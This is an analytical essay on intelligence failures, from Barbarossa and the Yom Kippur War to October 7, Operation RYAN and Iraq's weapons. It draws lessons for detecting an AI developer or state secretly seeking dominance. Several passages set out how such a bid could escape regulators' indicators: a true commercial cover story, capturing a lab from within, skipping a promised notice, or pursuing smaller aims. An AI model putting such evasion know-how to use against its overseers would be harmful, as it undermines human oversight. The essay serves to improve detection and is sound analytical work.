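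Germany's refusal to talk in the last week before the attack helped to distinguish invasion from bargaining, because someone who plans to demand concessions should be interested in hearing an offer. That week Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked to visit Berlin, and the Germans put him off. On 21 June the Soviet ambassador tried to see Joachim von Ribbentrop, Molotov's German counterpart, who had left the capital to avoid him. Moscow responded by telephoning its embassy several times that day to tell it to keep trying. Ribbentrop's deputy had written in his diary that the main worry was that Stalin might make a generous gesture and upset the plan, but Stalin couldn't read the diary. The refusal to talk wasn't conclusive, since a blackmailer might keep a victim waiting to increase the fear, but it was better evidence than another count of divisions.

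### British warnings and frightened officials

Stalin believed, correctly, that Britain wanted Germany and the Soviet Union to fight each other. This was a fair reason to discount Winston Churchill's warning of April 1941, since Britain might have sent it whether or not it was true. But Stalin mistakenly applied the same suspicion to sources that had no connection with Britain. When his ambassador in Berlin finally reported that an invasion was imminent, Stalin apparently concluded that British agents had fooled the ambassador. Steury observes that once Stalin suspected a conspiracy to deceive him about Germany, he took any hint of an ulterior motive as confirmation of how large the conspiracy was.

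His officials made this worse. Golikov suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's view, and his career flourished. Ivan Proskurov, Golikov's predecessor, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and a firing squad shot him in October 1941. The ambassador in London, Ivan Maisky, had received British intelligence about the German concentrations and still wrote to Moscow on 21 June that he considered an attack unlikely. Stalin may have thought that several well-placed people agreed with him, when they were mostly repeating his own opinion.

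That evening a German soldier crossed the border and warned of an attack within hours. Two senior commanders, Semyon Timoshenko and Georgy Zhukov, urged Stalin to put the western troops on high alert. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the soldier to provoke a conflict. Zhukov later recalled that anyone who told Stalin plainly that he was wrong could expect "to have coffee with Beria", the head of the secret police.

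### Whether Hitler deceived Stalin or Stalin deceived himself

Whaley attributes the surprise to Hitler's deliberate campaign of deception. Gabriel Gorodetsky's 1999 book, *Grand Delusion*, puts more weight on Stalin's own reasoning. Haslam's review of the book, *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941* (2000), describes Gorodetsky's Stalin as a level-headed statesman who trusted logic over his agents. He reasoned that Hitler would not attack before dealing with Britain, because fighting on two fronts would be a fatal mistake for Germany. Murphy is much harsher on Stalin. He thinks Soviet intelligence gave Stalin what he needed, and blames the failure to use it on Stalin's personality and the system he built.

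Haslam doubts that Stalin was level-headed. Stalin had wiped out two-thirds of the officer corps and executed many of his best foreign intelligence officers, which left him without contact with his agents in London throughout 1940. Steury accepts Murphy's verdict on Stalin but thinks Murphy is too quick to count events as warnings, such as German troop movements in July 1940 that may have had nothing to do with an invasion.

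The three explanations are compatible, and the British reaction helps in weighing them. British officials also came to believe in the ultimatum, and many still believed in it after their codebreakers had read German war orders. The deception was evidently good enough to fool people who didn't risk being shot for disagreeing, which supports Whaley. Gorodetsky's point about two fronts would have occurred to any sensible analyst. Murphy seems most persuasive about June, when the evidence had become much clearer and hardly anyone dared to press it on Stalin.

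### The story of the sheepskin coats

According to a popular story, told in detail in *The Chief Culprit* (Suvorov, 2008), Soviet intelligence thought it had found an infallible sign of invasion. An army that invaded Russia would need about six million sheepskin coats for the winter, so Golikov had agents watch the price of mutton across Europe, expecting it to fall when Germany slaughtered the sheep. The agents also collected the rags that German soldiers used to clean their guns, to see whether the army had switched to an oil that wouldn't freeze. Neither the price nor the oil changed, and Golikov assured Stalin that Germany wasn't preparing for war.

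The evidence for this is poor. Viktor Suvorov, the pseudonym of a former Soviet officer who settled in the West, says he heard the explanation in a lecture at the military intelligence academy and later found confirmation at headquarters, but he cites no document. He is best known for arguing that Hitler attacked just before Stalin could attack Germany, which most historians reject. In the March 1941 report that Suvorov quotes, Golikov gives a different reason for expecting no early attack, which is that Germany would first defeat Britain or make peace with it.

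Even if the story about counting sheep is untrue, it illustrates a mistake in reasoning. A sensible invasion of Russia required winter coats, but Hitler expected to win before winter and invaded without them. An analyst who waits for one preparation that seems indispensable is assuming that the adversary thinks so too. Likewise, an analyst who is sure that a developer must build an enormous data centre before trying to dominate the world could miss an attempt by one whose leaders believe, rightly or wrongly, that they can manage with the chips they have.

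### Why deceivers tell people what they already believe

Someone planning a deception can try to change what the target expects, or can reinforce that expectation and then do something else. Richards Heuer, who wrote about the psychology of intelligence analysis, argues in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981) that reinforcing an expectation is far easier than changing it.

People form impressions quickly and then fit new information into them. Analysts are especially prone to this because their evidence is ambiguous and arrives gradually, so no single report seems important enough to overturn the existing view. A deceiver who confirms that view can get away with leaks and clumsy mistakes, because the target will explain them away. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of its double agents in the eyes of the Germans, hoping to make the others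 look more reliable. The Germans refused to believe he had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved.

Heuer supports the argument with Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases where someone attempted it, and 79 per cent of the cases exploited what the target already believed. Some warning leaked out in every case. The success rate probably overstates how often deception works in general, because historians are more likely to notice a trick that led to a famous surprise than one that failed quietly.

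Telling analysts to be more alert to deception may not help. If they become suspicious of all their evidence, they have to decide what to discard, and they will tend to discard whatever doesn't fit what they already believe. Stalin was extremely alert to deception. He was right that his intelligence contained a lot of disinformation, but he dismissed the reports he didn't want to believe.

Heuer recommends setting out several hypotheses, some of which assume deception, and asking how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between them. For large and complex questions he also suggests a special staff to look for deception, since a single analyst can hardly make the strongest case for both sides. A Soviet official with that job might have asked what Germany would do differently if it wanted concessions, and noticed that Germany was refusing to hear any.

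### A cover story that is also true

The stories Germany told in 1941 were false. Germany had no demands for Stalin to accept, and a spy close enough to Hitler could have found that out. An AI developer that secretly wanted dominance would have a better cover, because its innocent explanation could be true. It could say it was building data centres to serve customers, and produce the customers, contracts and revenue. An auditor who confirmed every figure would show that the commercial purpose was real, but not that it was the only one. A state that used its AI in hospitals and factories could likewise have a second purpose.

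An observer can look for activity that a commercial purpose doesn't explain, but there may be little of it, since almost any research might lead to a future product. Turning away paying customers would be stronger evidence, but it may come late. Until then, a developer seeking dominance would want as much revenue as possible to pay for its bid, and would behave much like any other ambitious company.

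A developer that secretly sought dominance would hardly need to deceive anyone actively. Investors and regulators mostly expect companies to want money, and the developer could leave that assumption uncorrected. It could do the same with observers who expect a laboratory to care about safety because its founders always have.

Observers could also be misled by expecting something like the ultimatum. Suppose a developer has promised to notify its regulator before it lets AI systems run most of its research. The regulator sees new buildings and tighter secrecy, but because it has received no notice, it concludes that the change is still some way off. It then interprets each new sign as preparation for a change that the developer will announce first. The regulator should ask what it would expect to see if the developer had decided to skip the notice.

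### Treating missing evidence as proof

People who have learned about deception may start to see it everywhere. Heuer thinks deception appeals to analysts as an explanation because it makes sense of untidy facts and because finding it looks clever. It is also hard to give up. Heuer calls it "almost immune to disconfirmation", since almost any evidence can fit it. Whaley found ten cases in which one side obtained the other's detailed plans before an attack. The recipients believed all five fake sets of plans and rejected four of the five real ones as fakes.

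In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, shows how the problem arises with AI. A high-security military complex in south-west Beijing covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and the Financial Times has reported signs of underground construction there. Webster suggests that the complex could conceal a huge data centre for building artificial general intelligence. Its military purpose would explain the guards, and a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly hide their heat.

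Webster acknowledges that this is speculative and presents the article as his personal opinion. He thinks the site probably does serve as a hardened command centre. He says that his own review, which he calls preliminary and non-specialist, found no public sign of large AI computing facilities there, but adds that a Communist Party committed to a covert programme would of course try to conceal it.

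That is true, and it explains why a secret data centre might exist without anybody having found it, but it is no reason to think that one does. If there were no data centre, there would also be no evidence of one, so a search that finds nothing should make an observer at least slightly less suspicious. How much less depends on how likely the search was to find a data centre if one existed, and a quick look by a non-specialist should change little. The size of the complex, the guards and the lake show only that the site might be suitable, and much the same could be said of any large American base beside a river.

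Heuer suggests asking what visible signs a secret plan would produce and how likely anyone would be to see them. Webster himself thinks the people running a covert programme would want one enormous campus so that its chips could communicate quickly. A lake might disguise some of the campus's heat but not its power lines. Analysts could look for those lines, deliveries of cooling equipment, and large numbers of chips missing from elsewhere. A competent search that found none of them would be good evidence against a campus on the scale Webster has in mind, though the army might have buried its own generators.

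They should also ask why Beijing would want to hide such a programme. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* reports that general intelligence is already a top priority for the Party's technology planners, and that a publicly funded institute in Beijing is devoted to it. If that is right, a secret campus would need some purpose that the open programme could not serve, and the size of a military complex does not show what that purpose might be.

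## The Yom Kippur War and checking the ruling assumption

In October 1973 Israel could see Egyptian and Syrian forces massing on its borders, much as Stalin had seen the German army in 1941. Israeli analysts also had an innocent explanation for what they saw. Egypt encouraged this explanation, but it came mainly from an assumption the analysts had held for years. Both armies attacked at about 2 p.m. on 6 October, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israel eventually drove them back but lost more than 2,600 soldiers in 19 days of fighting.

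### The Concept

Israelis call the assumption "the Concept". The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise, set out its two parts. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force at its bases. The second was that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Egypt did not yet have the bombers or missiles it needed, so the Concept implied that neither country would attack.

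The Concept rested on good evidence. Israel had excellent sources in Egypt, including Ashraf Marwan, a close aide of President Anwar Sadat who spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Egypt's leaders really had believed they needed a way to hit Israeli airfields before they could retake the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Sadat had publicly called 1971 the year of decision, and it passed without a war, as the Concept predicted.

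In 1972 Sadat changed his plan and decided to cross the Suez Canal, seize a strip of Sinai and hold it, hoping to force negotiations over the rest. Egyptian troops would stay within range of the anti-aircraft missiles on their own side of the canal, so Egypt no longer needed weapons that could reach Israel's airfields. Israeli analysts had correctly worked out that Egypt would need those weapons for a large war, and they kept watching for them while Egypt prepared this limited attack.

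The second part of the Concept misled analysts about Syria too. On 25 September 1973 King Hussein of Jordan told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, at a secret meeting that the Syrian army was in position to attack. Analysts discounted this good evidence because they were sure that Syria would not fight without Egypt and, based on an outdated belief about Egyptian bombers, that Egypt would not fight yet.

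### The alarm in spring

Marwan and another Egyptian source had been warning Israel since April 1973 that Sadat was getting ready for war, according to the Indian magazine Open. The Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, took the danger seriously and put the army through months of expensive preparations. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely, and his reputation rose when no attack came.

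The quiet spring was much weaker evidence for the Concept than it seemed, because it fit nearly any theory of Egyptian intentions. Suppose an analyst was 80 per cent sure of the Concept and thought that, if it was true, the chance of no attack that spring was 98 per cent. If it was false and Sadat was planning a limited war, he could still have picked a later date, so the chance of no attack that spring might have been 80 per cent. When no attack came, the analyst's confidence in the Concept should have risen only from 80 to about 83 per cent.

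It is also unclear whether Sadat meant to attack that May. He later wrote that he had never meant to and had staged the crisis to mislead Israel. Others think he did mean to attack and postponed. If they are right, the warnings were accurate when Israel received them, and Zeira was right that no attack would come in May but wrong about Sadat's intentions.

### The last week

On 1 October the Egyptian army began what it called a large exercise. The forces along both fronts were larger than any Israel had seen there, but Israeli analysts explained them as an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria. Israeli aircraft had shot down about a dozen Syrian planes in September, so Syria could plausibly have feared another attack.

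Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer on the Egyptian front, disagreed. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, he gave his superior documents on 1 and 3 October that pointed to preparations for war, but the documents did not reach the heads of military intelligence. Most Egyptian officers believed in the exercise too, so anyone listening to their conversations would mostly have heard about that. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* gives that figure for two days before the attack.

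On the night of 4 October the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Syria and Egypt. This was much better evidence of war than another count of tanks, because an exercise gave Moscow no reason to evacuate them. Analysts considered whether the Soviets had quarrelled with their allies, as they had in 1972 when Sadat sent thousands of Soviet advisers home, but a quarrel with both countries on the same night would have been a strange coincidence. Zeira later testified that the evacuation troubled him because he could not explain it. Still, his directorate kept calling the probability of war "low", and even "lower than low".

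Israel had planted battery-powered listening devices inside Egypt, and Zeira told the commission that he relied on them to show whether the analysts were wrong. Israel's leaders believed that the devices were on and had picked up nothing unusual. By most accounts, Zeira had left them off except for a few hours, because using them might expose them and he did not think an attack was close. He denied this. If those accounts are right, he kept the devices off because he trusted the Concept, and their silence then made his superiors more confident in it.

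Late on 5 October Marwan met the Mossad's director in London and told him that war would start the next day. At about 4.30 a.m. military intelligence passed on a warning that the attack would come at 6 p.m. Meir sided with Elazar against her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and ordered a full mobilisation of the reserves. The attack came four hours earlier than expected, before the reserves could reach the front.

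### Analysts, personalities and politicians

The Agranat Commission blamed the failure on three things. Analysts clung to the Concept after it had become obsolete. Zeira had promised, without grounds, to give the army enough notice to call up its reserves, and the army had based its defence plans on that promise. When warnings arrived in the last days before the war, the analysts interpreted them to fit what they already believed.

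The commission recommended removing Zeira, Elazar and the head of the research department, Arye Shalev. Shalev had testified that he was flexible about the Concept and reassessed it from time to time. The commission compared this testimony with his department's papers and found that his evaluations never departed from the Concept. Comparing what analysts say about their flexibility with what they wrote is a good way to check whether they are open-minded, and it works equally well for people who follow AI companies.

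Uri Bar-Joseph, a leading historian of the surprise attack, puts more weight on the people involved. He argues that many officers saw the danger and Zeira ignored them. Keinon, in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, describes an officer reprimanded for predicting that Syria would attack. In 2003, Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski argued that Zeira and his chief analyst on Egypt had an unusually strong need for closure, a wish for a definite answer so they could be done with the question. Webster and Kruglanski (1994), in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure*, had developed a questionnaire to measure this need, covering desire for predictability, preference for order, discomfort with ambiguity, decisiveness and closed-mindedness.

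The description fits the commission's account of Zeira as very able, very sure of himself and quick to act as the final judge of intelligence questions. But Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski had to infer his personality largely from the behaviour they wanted to explain. In the spring the same decisiveness had looked like good judgment. The argument is more useful as a warning about how to organise analysis. Only one body in Israel assessed intelligence for the government, so nobody outside it could correct a director who disliked doubt.

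The historian Yigal Kipnis thinks this discussion places too little blame on the politicians. According to Daigle's review of his book, Kipnis blames Meir for rejecting an Egyptian offer of peace talks in the seven months before the war. In Jewish Journal's *The 1973 Exchange, Part 1*, he says that Zeira's mistakes had almost no effect on Meir and Dayan's decisions. He thinks they acted on political considerations, including an obligation to the United States to hold back in response to Egyptian moves.

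Kipnis is persuasive about why there was a war. Grabo's questions about an attacker include whether its other options have run out, and Meir had helped to close off Sadat's best alternative to war. The commission didn't examine this because the government had asked it about intelligence and readiness. It cleared Meir and Dayan of direct responsibility. Kipnis is less convincing about the intelligence estimates. Meir mobilised the whole army within hours of hearing that war was certain, which suggests that an earlier warning would have mattered. Still, politicians could have asked more questions. Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* quotes a minister who first heard at noon on Yom Kippur that there might be a war, and who asked why the cabinet hadn't met when there had been information ten days earlier.

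### 7 October 2023

Israeli intelligence spent decades trying to keep this from happening again. It set up a department to argue against the prevailing view, and that department was still operating on 7 October 2023, when about 5,000 gunmen from Hamas and other groups broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

Israel first obtained a version of the plan for the attack in 2018, and a more detailed one, which it called Jericho Wall, in May 2022. According to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*, the army's own inquiry found in February 2025 that officers had regarded the plan as an unrealistic statement of long-term hopes. They assumed that Hamas did not want a large war. The inquiry also found no deep discussion of the question "What if we are wrong?"

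Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* describes how little the plan affected Israel's preparations. The most extreme surprise attack that the regional command prepared for involved several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said he had not heard of the plan before the war. Some senior officers who read the 2022 version did not know that Israel had found the plan's core in 2018, so they could not see that Hamas had been working on it for years.

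It was reasonable to think Hamas might never decide to carry out its plan. The plan's author, Raed Saad, opposed it because he expected Israel to destroy Gaza in response. An Israeli spy who had talked only to Saad might have been reassured. But Hamas's leaders removed Saad from his post after the disagreement, a sign that they wanted something different.

Hamas had also rehearsed the attack. Shortly before it took place, a sergeant in military intelligence known as "V" emailed senior officers that Jericho Wall was "no longer a plan only on paper", according to IDA, an American defence research institute. Ynetnews reports that only two or three junior people insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. Bar-Joseph sees this as worse than 1973. He told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people in military intelligence gave warnings in 1973, while most of the directorate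 was wrong in 2023.

From 5 October until two hours before the attack, Hamas operatives activated Israeli SIM cards. NPR's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that agents dismissed this because a similar number had been activated during the same period a year earlier without an attack. As in the spring of 1973, they treated the earlier absence of an attack as proof that the activity was harmless. Investigators later concluded that Hamas had come close to launching the plan at least twice in the previous two years without Israel noticing.

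The other inquiries of 2025 reached similar conclusions. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, found that forces had not prepared for the plan because it had been handled poorly for several years, according to Israel Hayom's *Failure in handling intelligence* (2025). In November a panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman listed six causes, including a failure to engage with Jericho Wall. The panel had reviewed 25 earlier investigations and interviewed 80 officials, Lappin notes in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. It did not think that Israel had lacked intelligence, Israel National News reports. All three inquiries came from inside the security services. The politicians' part is less clear, because Israel still had no state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the attack, as Helm (2026) describes in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led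 to October 7 rampage?*

Appointing critics may not fix the problem. Ynetnews reports that in the weeks before the attack, the army set up "red teams" to challenge its assumptions about Hamas. At the end of September, the teams reported that Hamas's leader was being pragmatic and did not want to escalate, which was largely what everyone already thought. More conclusions were due in November, the month after the attack.

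### Writing the assumption down

The red teams might have done better if the army had already written down what would change its mind. American intelligence agencies teach a simple exercise of this kind, the key assumptions check. The analyst writes down the ruling view and everything that must be true for it to hold. For each item, the analyst records what would show that it was false, who would see that evidence, and whether anyone is looking for it.

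In 1973 the list of assumptions about Egypt would have been short: Sadat wanted to retake all of Sinai by force, he could not do so while Israel's air force was intact, and he lacked the long-range bombers or missiles he needed to counter it. Israeli intelligence followed Egypt's weapons closely but was wrong about the first item, what Sadat wanted. With that assumption written down, an analyst could have asked what Egypt would do if it wanted less. In the last part of the exercise, analysts would have asked whether the listening devices were on.

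Rejecting an assumption because it fails the check does not prove its opposite. If analysts had dropped the Concept on 1 October, they would have seen that they had no good reason to call war improbable while two armies were ready to fight on the border, but they still would not have known that Egypt was about to attack.

### "No one can seek dominance without far more chips"

Many people who watch AI developers hold something like this view, which closely resembles the Concept. It rests on good evidence, since computing power has driven much of AI's progress. It is also convenient, because chips are among the easiest things to track. If it is wrong, observers will miss a real bid for dominance.

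| What must be true | What would overturn it |
|---|---|
| A bid for dominance needs the best general-purpose AI | A developer gets a decisive tool in one field, such as disabling nuclear forces, from an ordinary model |
| The best AI needs far more chips than rivals have | A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips repeatedly matches its best models within weeks |
| A developer must acquire the chips itself | A group steals a leading model, or takes control of a laboratory or government that already has the chips |
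| Outsiders would notice the chips | Investigators find a large cluster that was missing from every public estimate |
| The developer's leaders also think they need the chips | Insiders describe a plan that relies on better methods |

The second row is already somewhat in doubt. DeepSeek came close to the American leaders in January 2025 with fewer chips than many observers had thought necessary, although this doesn't show that a developer could pull far ahead that way. The third row looks weakest, because a faction that captured a leading laboratory from within would not need to buy any chips, and chip records would show nothing unusual. The last row matters because leaders who wrongly believed they had found a shortcut could still try to gain dominance.

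The check narrows the assumption to the claim that a developer that starts behind and wants to outgrow all its rivals probably needs far more chips. Tracking chips is therefore a good way to look for that plan, but an observer who has tracked nothing else should not conclude that nobody is seeking dominance.

Each row also needs someone to watch it. A regulator may feel safe because no employee has reported a stolen model or a private plan, but that silence means little if employees don't know about the reporting channel or are afraid to use it. The regulator can test the channel, just as Israel's leaders could have asked for a recording from the listening devices.

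### "Every leading developer is racing for dominance"

An observer who believes this will make the opposite mistake and see hostile intentions that don't exist. The belief is true only if the leaders of every top laboratory, and of the governments behind them, think AI can confer a decisive advantage. They must also want that advantage for themselves, not be satisfied with profit or parity, and be acting on that wish, so that they would turn down a good chance to end the race on equal terms.

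A single clear exception would show that the "every" in the assumption is wrong. The exception might be a leader that accepted a limit that rivals could verify and that made it lose its lead, or one that regularly sold its best model to everyone soon after training it. Some evidence of this kind already exists, such as Washington's loosening of chip controls on China and the unsettled debate over whether Beijing is racing at all.

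People who hold this view can explain away almost anything. If a laboratory sells its best model, it is raising money for the race. If it publishes the model, it is undercutting a rival, and if it calls for a slowdown, it is protecting its lead. Each explanation is sometimes correct, which makes the habit hard to notice. Israeli analysts explained away Egyptian tanks in the same way, although they underestimated a threat rather than overestimating one. Writing down the exceptions in advance helps because it makes the observer decide what a sale or a limit would mean before knowing which company will offer it.

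Much of the view's appeal comes from the word "racing". There is plenty of evidence that developers are racing to be first, but much less that they are racing to dominate. An observer who lists the two claims separately will see that evidence for the first has been counted as evidence for both.

### Smaller aims than the indicator expects

Sadat avoided triggering Israel's main indicator because he wanted less than Israeli analysts thought. An AI developer with limited aims could avoid triggering indicators in the same way. Buying far more chips than anyone else is an indicator that a developer wants to outgrow the whole world, but a company that only wanted to make its own government depend on it could use the chips it already had and a few exclusive contracts. Similarly, developing the means to disable nuclear forces is an indicator that a state wants to disarm its strongest rivals, but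 a state that wanted to bully a non-nuclear neighbour wouldn't need to do so.

An observer who reported that neither of these developers has a dominance intention would, strictly speaking, be correct. The report could still be badly misleading, because limited gains can lead to larger ones. Egypt's army took only a strip of Sinai in 1973 and came close to disaster before the ceasefire. But the war led to negotiations, and under the 1979 peace treaty Egypt got the whole peninsula back without ever acquiring the means to destroy Israel's air force. Similarly, a company that controlled the government of the leading AI power would be much better placed to seek dominance than before, and might only then start wanting to. An observer should therefore write down the aim each indicator was designed to detect, then look for a smaller aim that a developer could pursue without setting it off.

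## False alarms about intentions that were not there

Governments have also seen hostile intentions that were not there, sometimes because they were determined not to be surprised again. An analyst who studied only Pearl Harbor, Barbarossa and the Yom Kippur War would miss this mistake and learn to take every threat more seriously.

### Operation RYAN

In March 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, secretly told his officers about a new effort to detect a surprise nuclear attack by the West, according to a document published by the National Security Archive (2018). The effort was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". No Western government was planning such an attack. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, traces the fear partly to Barbarossa, Germany's surprise invasion in 1941, which the Soviet commanders of the 1980s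 had lived through as young men.

In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London station twenty tasks, described in Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*. They included checking how much blood the blood banks held and watching the heads of churches and banks. The KGB's 1984 catalogue, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack*, is much longer. The table lists some of its indicators alongside other possible causes.

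| Indicator | Other possible causes |
|---|---|
| Unusually many official cars parked at the White House | A budget dispute or a state visit |
| Former presidents arriving in Washington | A funeral |
| Officials suddenly leaving dinners at the same time | Any urgent news |
| The president meeting the press less often | A scandal |
| Crews arming aircraft outside the usual alert force with nuclear bombs | A very realistic exercise |
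| Tugs towing warships out to sea because nobody can repair them in time | Very little in peacetime |

The last two are rare steps of the kind Grabo thought most useful. Most of the political indicators would appear in any busy week in Washington. The catalogue's political section lists 53 specific signs of an attack and none that would be evidence against one. Some of the KGB's indicators also showed how little it knew about the West. It had officers in London watch the price of blood at donor centres, although British donors were not paid, as the Nuclear Museum points out.

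Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, recalled that his colleagues were sceptical of RYAN but reported alarming information anyway, because nobody wanted to lose standing at headquarters by contradicting its view. The reports alarmed headquarters, which asked for more. An officer could truthfully report that lights were on late in a ministry. But headquarters could easily mistake many such reports for independent evidence, even though it had told every station what to look for.

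RYAN also became hard to stop. The KGB created 300 posts for it, and its monthly reports continued into 1989, when the Cold War was nearly over. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, called it a "burdensome waste of time", yet East Germany reported that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators on the list by 1986.

### How close Able Archer came to war

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert. American eavesdroppers later reported that one Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, knew only part of this at the time and advised against raising the American alert level. In a memo republished by the National Security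 Archive, he wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known the rest.

American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, reviewed the evidence in 1990 and disagreed. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarises the board's report, which the government had just declassified. After more than 75 interviews, the board found that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". It thought American analysts had made an especially grave error in assuming that the Kremlin knew, as they did, that the United States was not going to start a war.

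Miles thinks there was no near miss. He argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983, so nobody would have launched missiles because of it. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, and their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, spent its next meeting on domestic business. According to Miles, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise began simulating the use of nuclear weapons, although the 1990 review found that most Soviet military flights stayed suspended until the 10th. He also shows that the most alarming claim, that Moscow told its stations a countdown to a nuclear strike might have begun, depends almost entirely on Gordievsky's memory.

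Miles is persuasive about the Soviet leaders. He offers less to counter the evidence of military preparations, which came from intercepted messages and photographs as well as from Gordievsky. Soviet commanders could have armed their aircraft as a precaution without their government expecting an attack. Many of the retired officers who later denied any scare had their own reputations to consider, and most of the Soviet archives are still closed. The National Security Archive (2025) quotes a Soviet General Staff analysis from February 1984 that found it difficult to tell NATO's exercises from preparations for real aggression. Most likely, some commanders were worried but the Politburo was not. Even so, the situation could have become much more dangerous if Perroots had put American aircraft on alert too.

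RYAN may also have been tracking the wrong thing. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of East Germany's secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough military superiority to "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". In January 1984 Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the White House staff, similarly judged that Soviet leaders worried less about an immediate clash than about a decisive shift in the balance of power in five or ten years. Counting cars at the White House could not have shown whether that fear, which is close to the one people now have about AI, was justified.

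### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found some old chemical shells, but no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

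Iraq's record made the judgment easy to believe. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a nuclear programme far more advanced than American analysts had thought, and until 1995 Iraq denied having made biological weapons. The analysts did not want to underestimate Saddam again.

They then read ambiguous purchases in light of that record. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy correctly judged that they were more likely to be for artillery rockets.

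The claim that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons came almost entirely from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him but would not let the Americans do so. He later admitted making the story up. The commission found that daily briefings for senior officials repeated such claims so often that a few sources looked like many.

The commission also found that analysts had seen more activity at suspected chemical weapons sites in 2002 partly because satellites were photographing those sites more often. Anyone who starts watching an AI developer more closely could make the same mistake, since they will see more suspicious events even if the developer's behaviour hasn't changed.

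Saddam's conduct made him look guilty. Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, but it did much of this secretly and without adequate records, so it could not prove they were gone. He also wanted Iran to think he might still have them. Some of his generals were shocked when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had none. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played the United Nations a recording of one Iraqi officer telling another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Powell presented this as concealment, but American military researchers who later studied captured Iraqi documents concluded that the officers were trying to comply with the UN's demands. Someone hiding a forbidden weapon and someone who no longer had it could both give much the same order to remove every trace of it.

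Jervis, who had distinguished signals from indices decades earlier, argued in his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails* that the judgment was wrong but not unreasonable. Nobody had offered a more plausible explanation of Saddam's behaviour before the war, and intelligence services in countries that opposed the invasion also suspected that he had such weapons. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably not led them to the opposite conclusion. Like the commission, he did not think political pressure was the main cause. Paul Pillar, who had been the senior American intelligence analyst for the region, put more blame on politicians, arguing that they had used intelligence to justify a war they had already chosen.

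Jervis is convincing about what analysts should have thought in October 2002, but his defence is weaker for March 2003. By then UN inspectors had been back in Iraq for almost four months and had visited hundreds of sites, including some that American intelligence had suggested, without finding stockpiles. Those results should have lowered the agencies' confidence considerably.

An AI company could end up in Saddam's position even without his history. Suppose it secretly trained a model for hacking, changed its mind, and deleted the model and its records without telling anyone. If a regulator later learned of the project, the company could not prove that the model was gone, and the missing records would look like a cover-up.

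### The German atomic bomb

The fear of a German atomic bomb began with good evidence. German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could be split. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that this might lead to extremely powerful bombs. He noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official was attached to an institute in Berlin where scientists were repeating American work on uranium. The German army did start a uranium programme that year.

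In 1942 the German army decided that an atomic bomb would not come in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who kept funding reactor work at a modest level. That summer the US Army set up the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, roughly a thousand times what Germany spent. The Germans never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

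The Americans did not know that Germany had no large bomb project. They saw few signs of one, but they were hiding an enormous project of their own, so they knew it could be done. They also knew that Germany wanted heavy water from Norway, though the Germans wanted it for reactor experiments. British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that Germany was not working on a bomb on a large scale, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not think that conclusion was certain enough.

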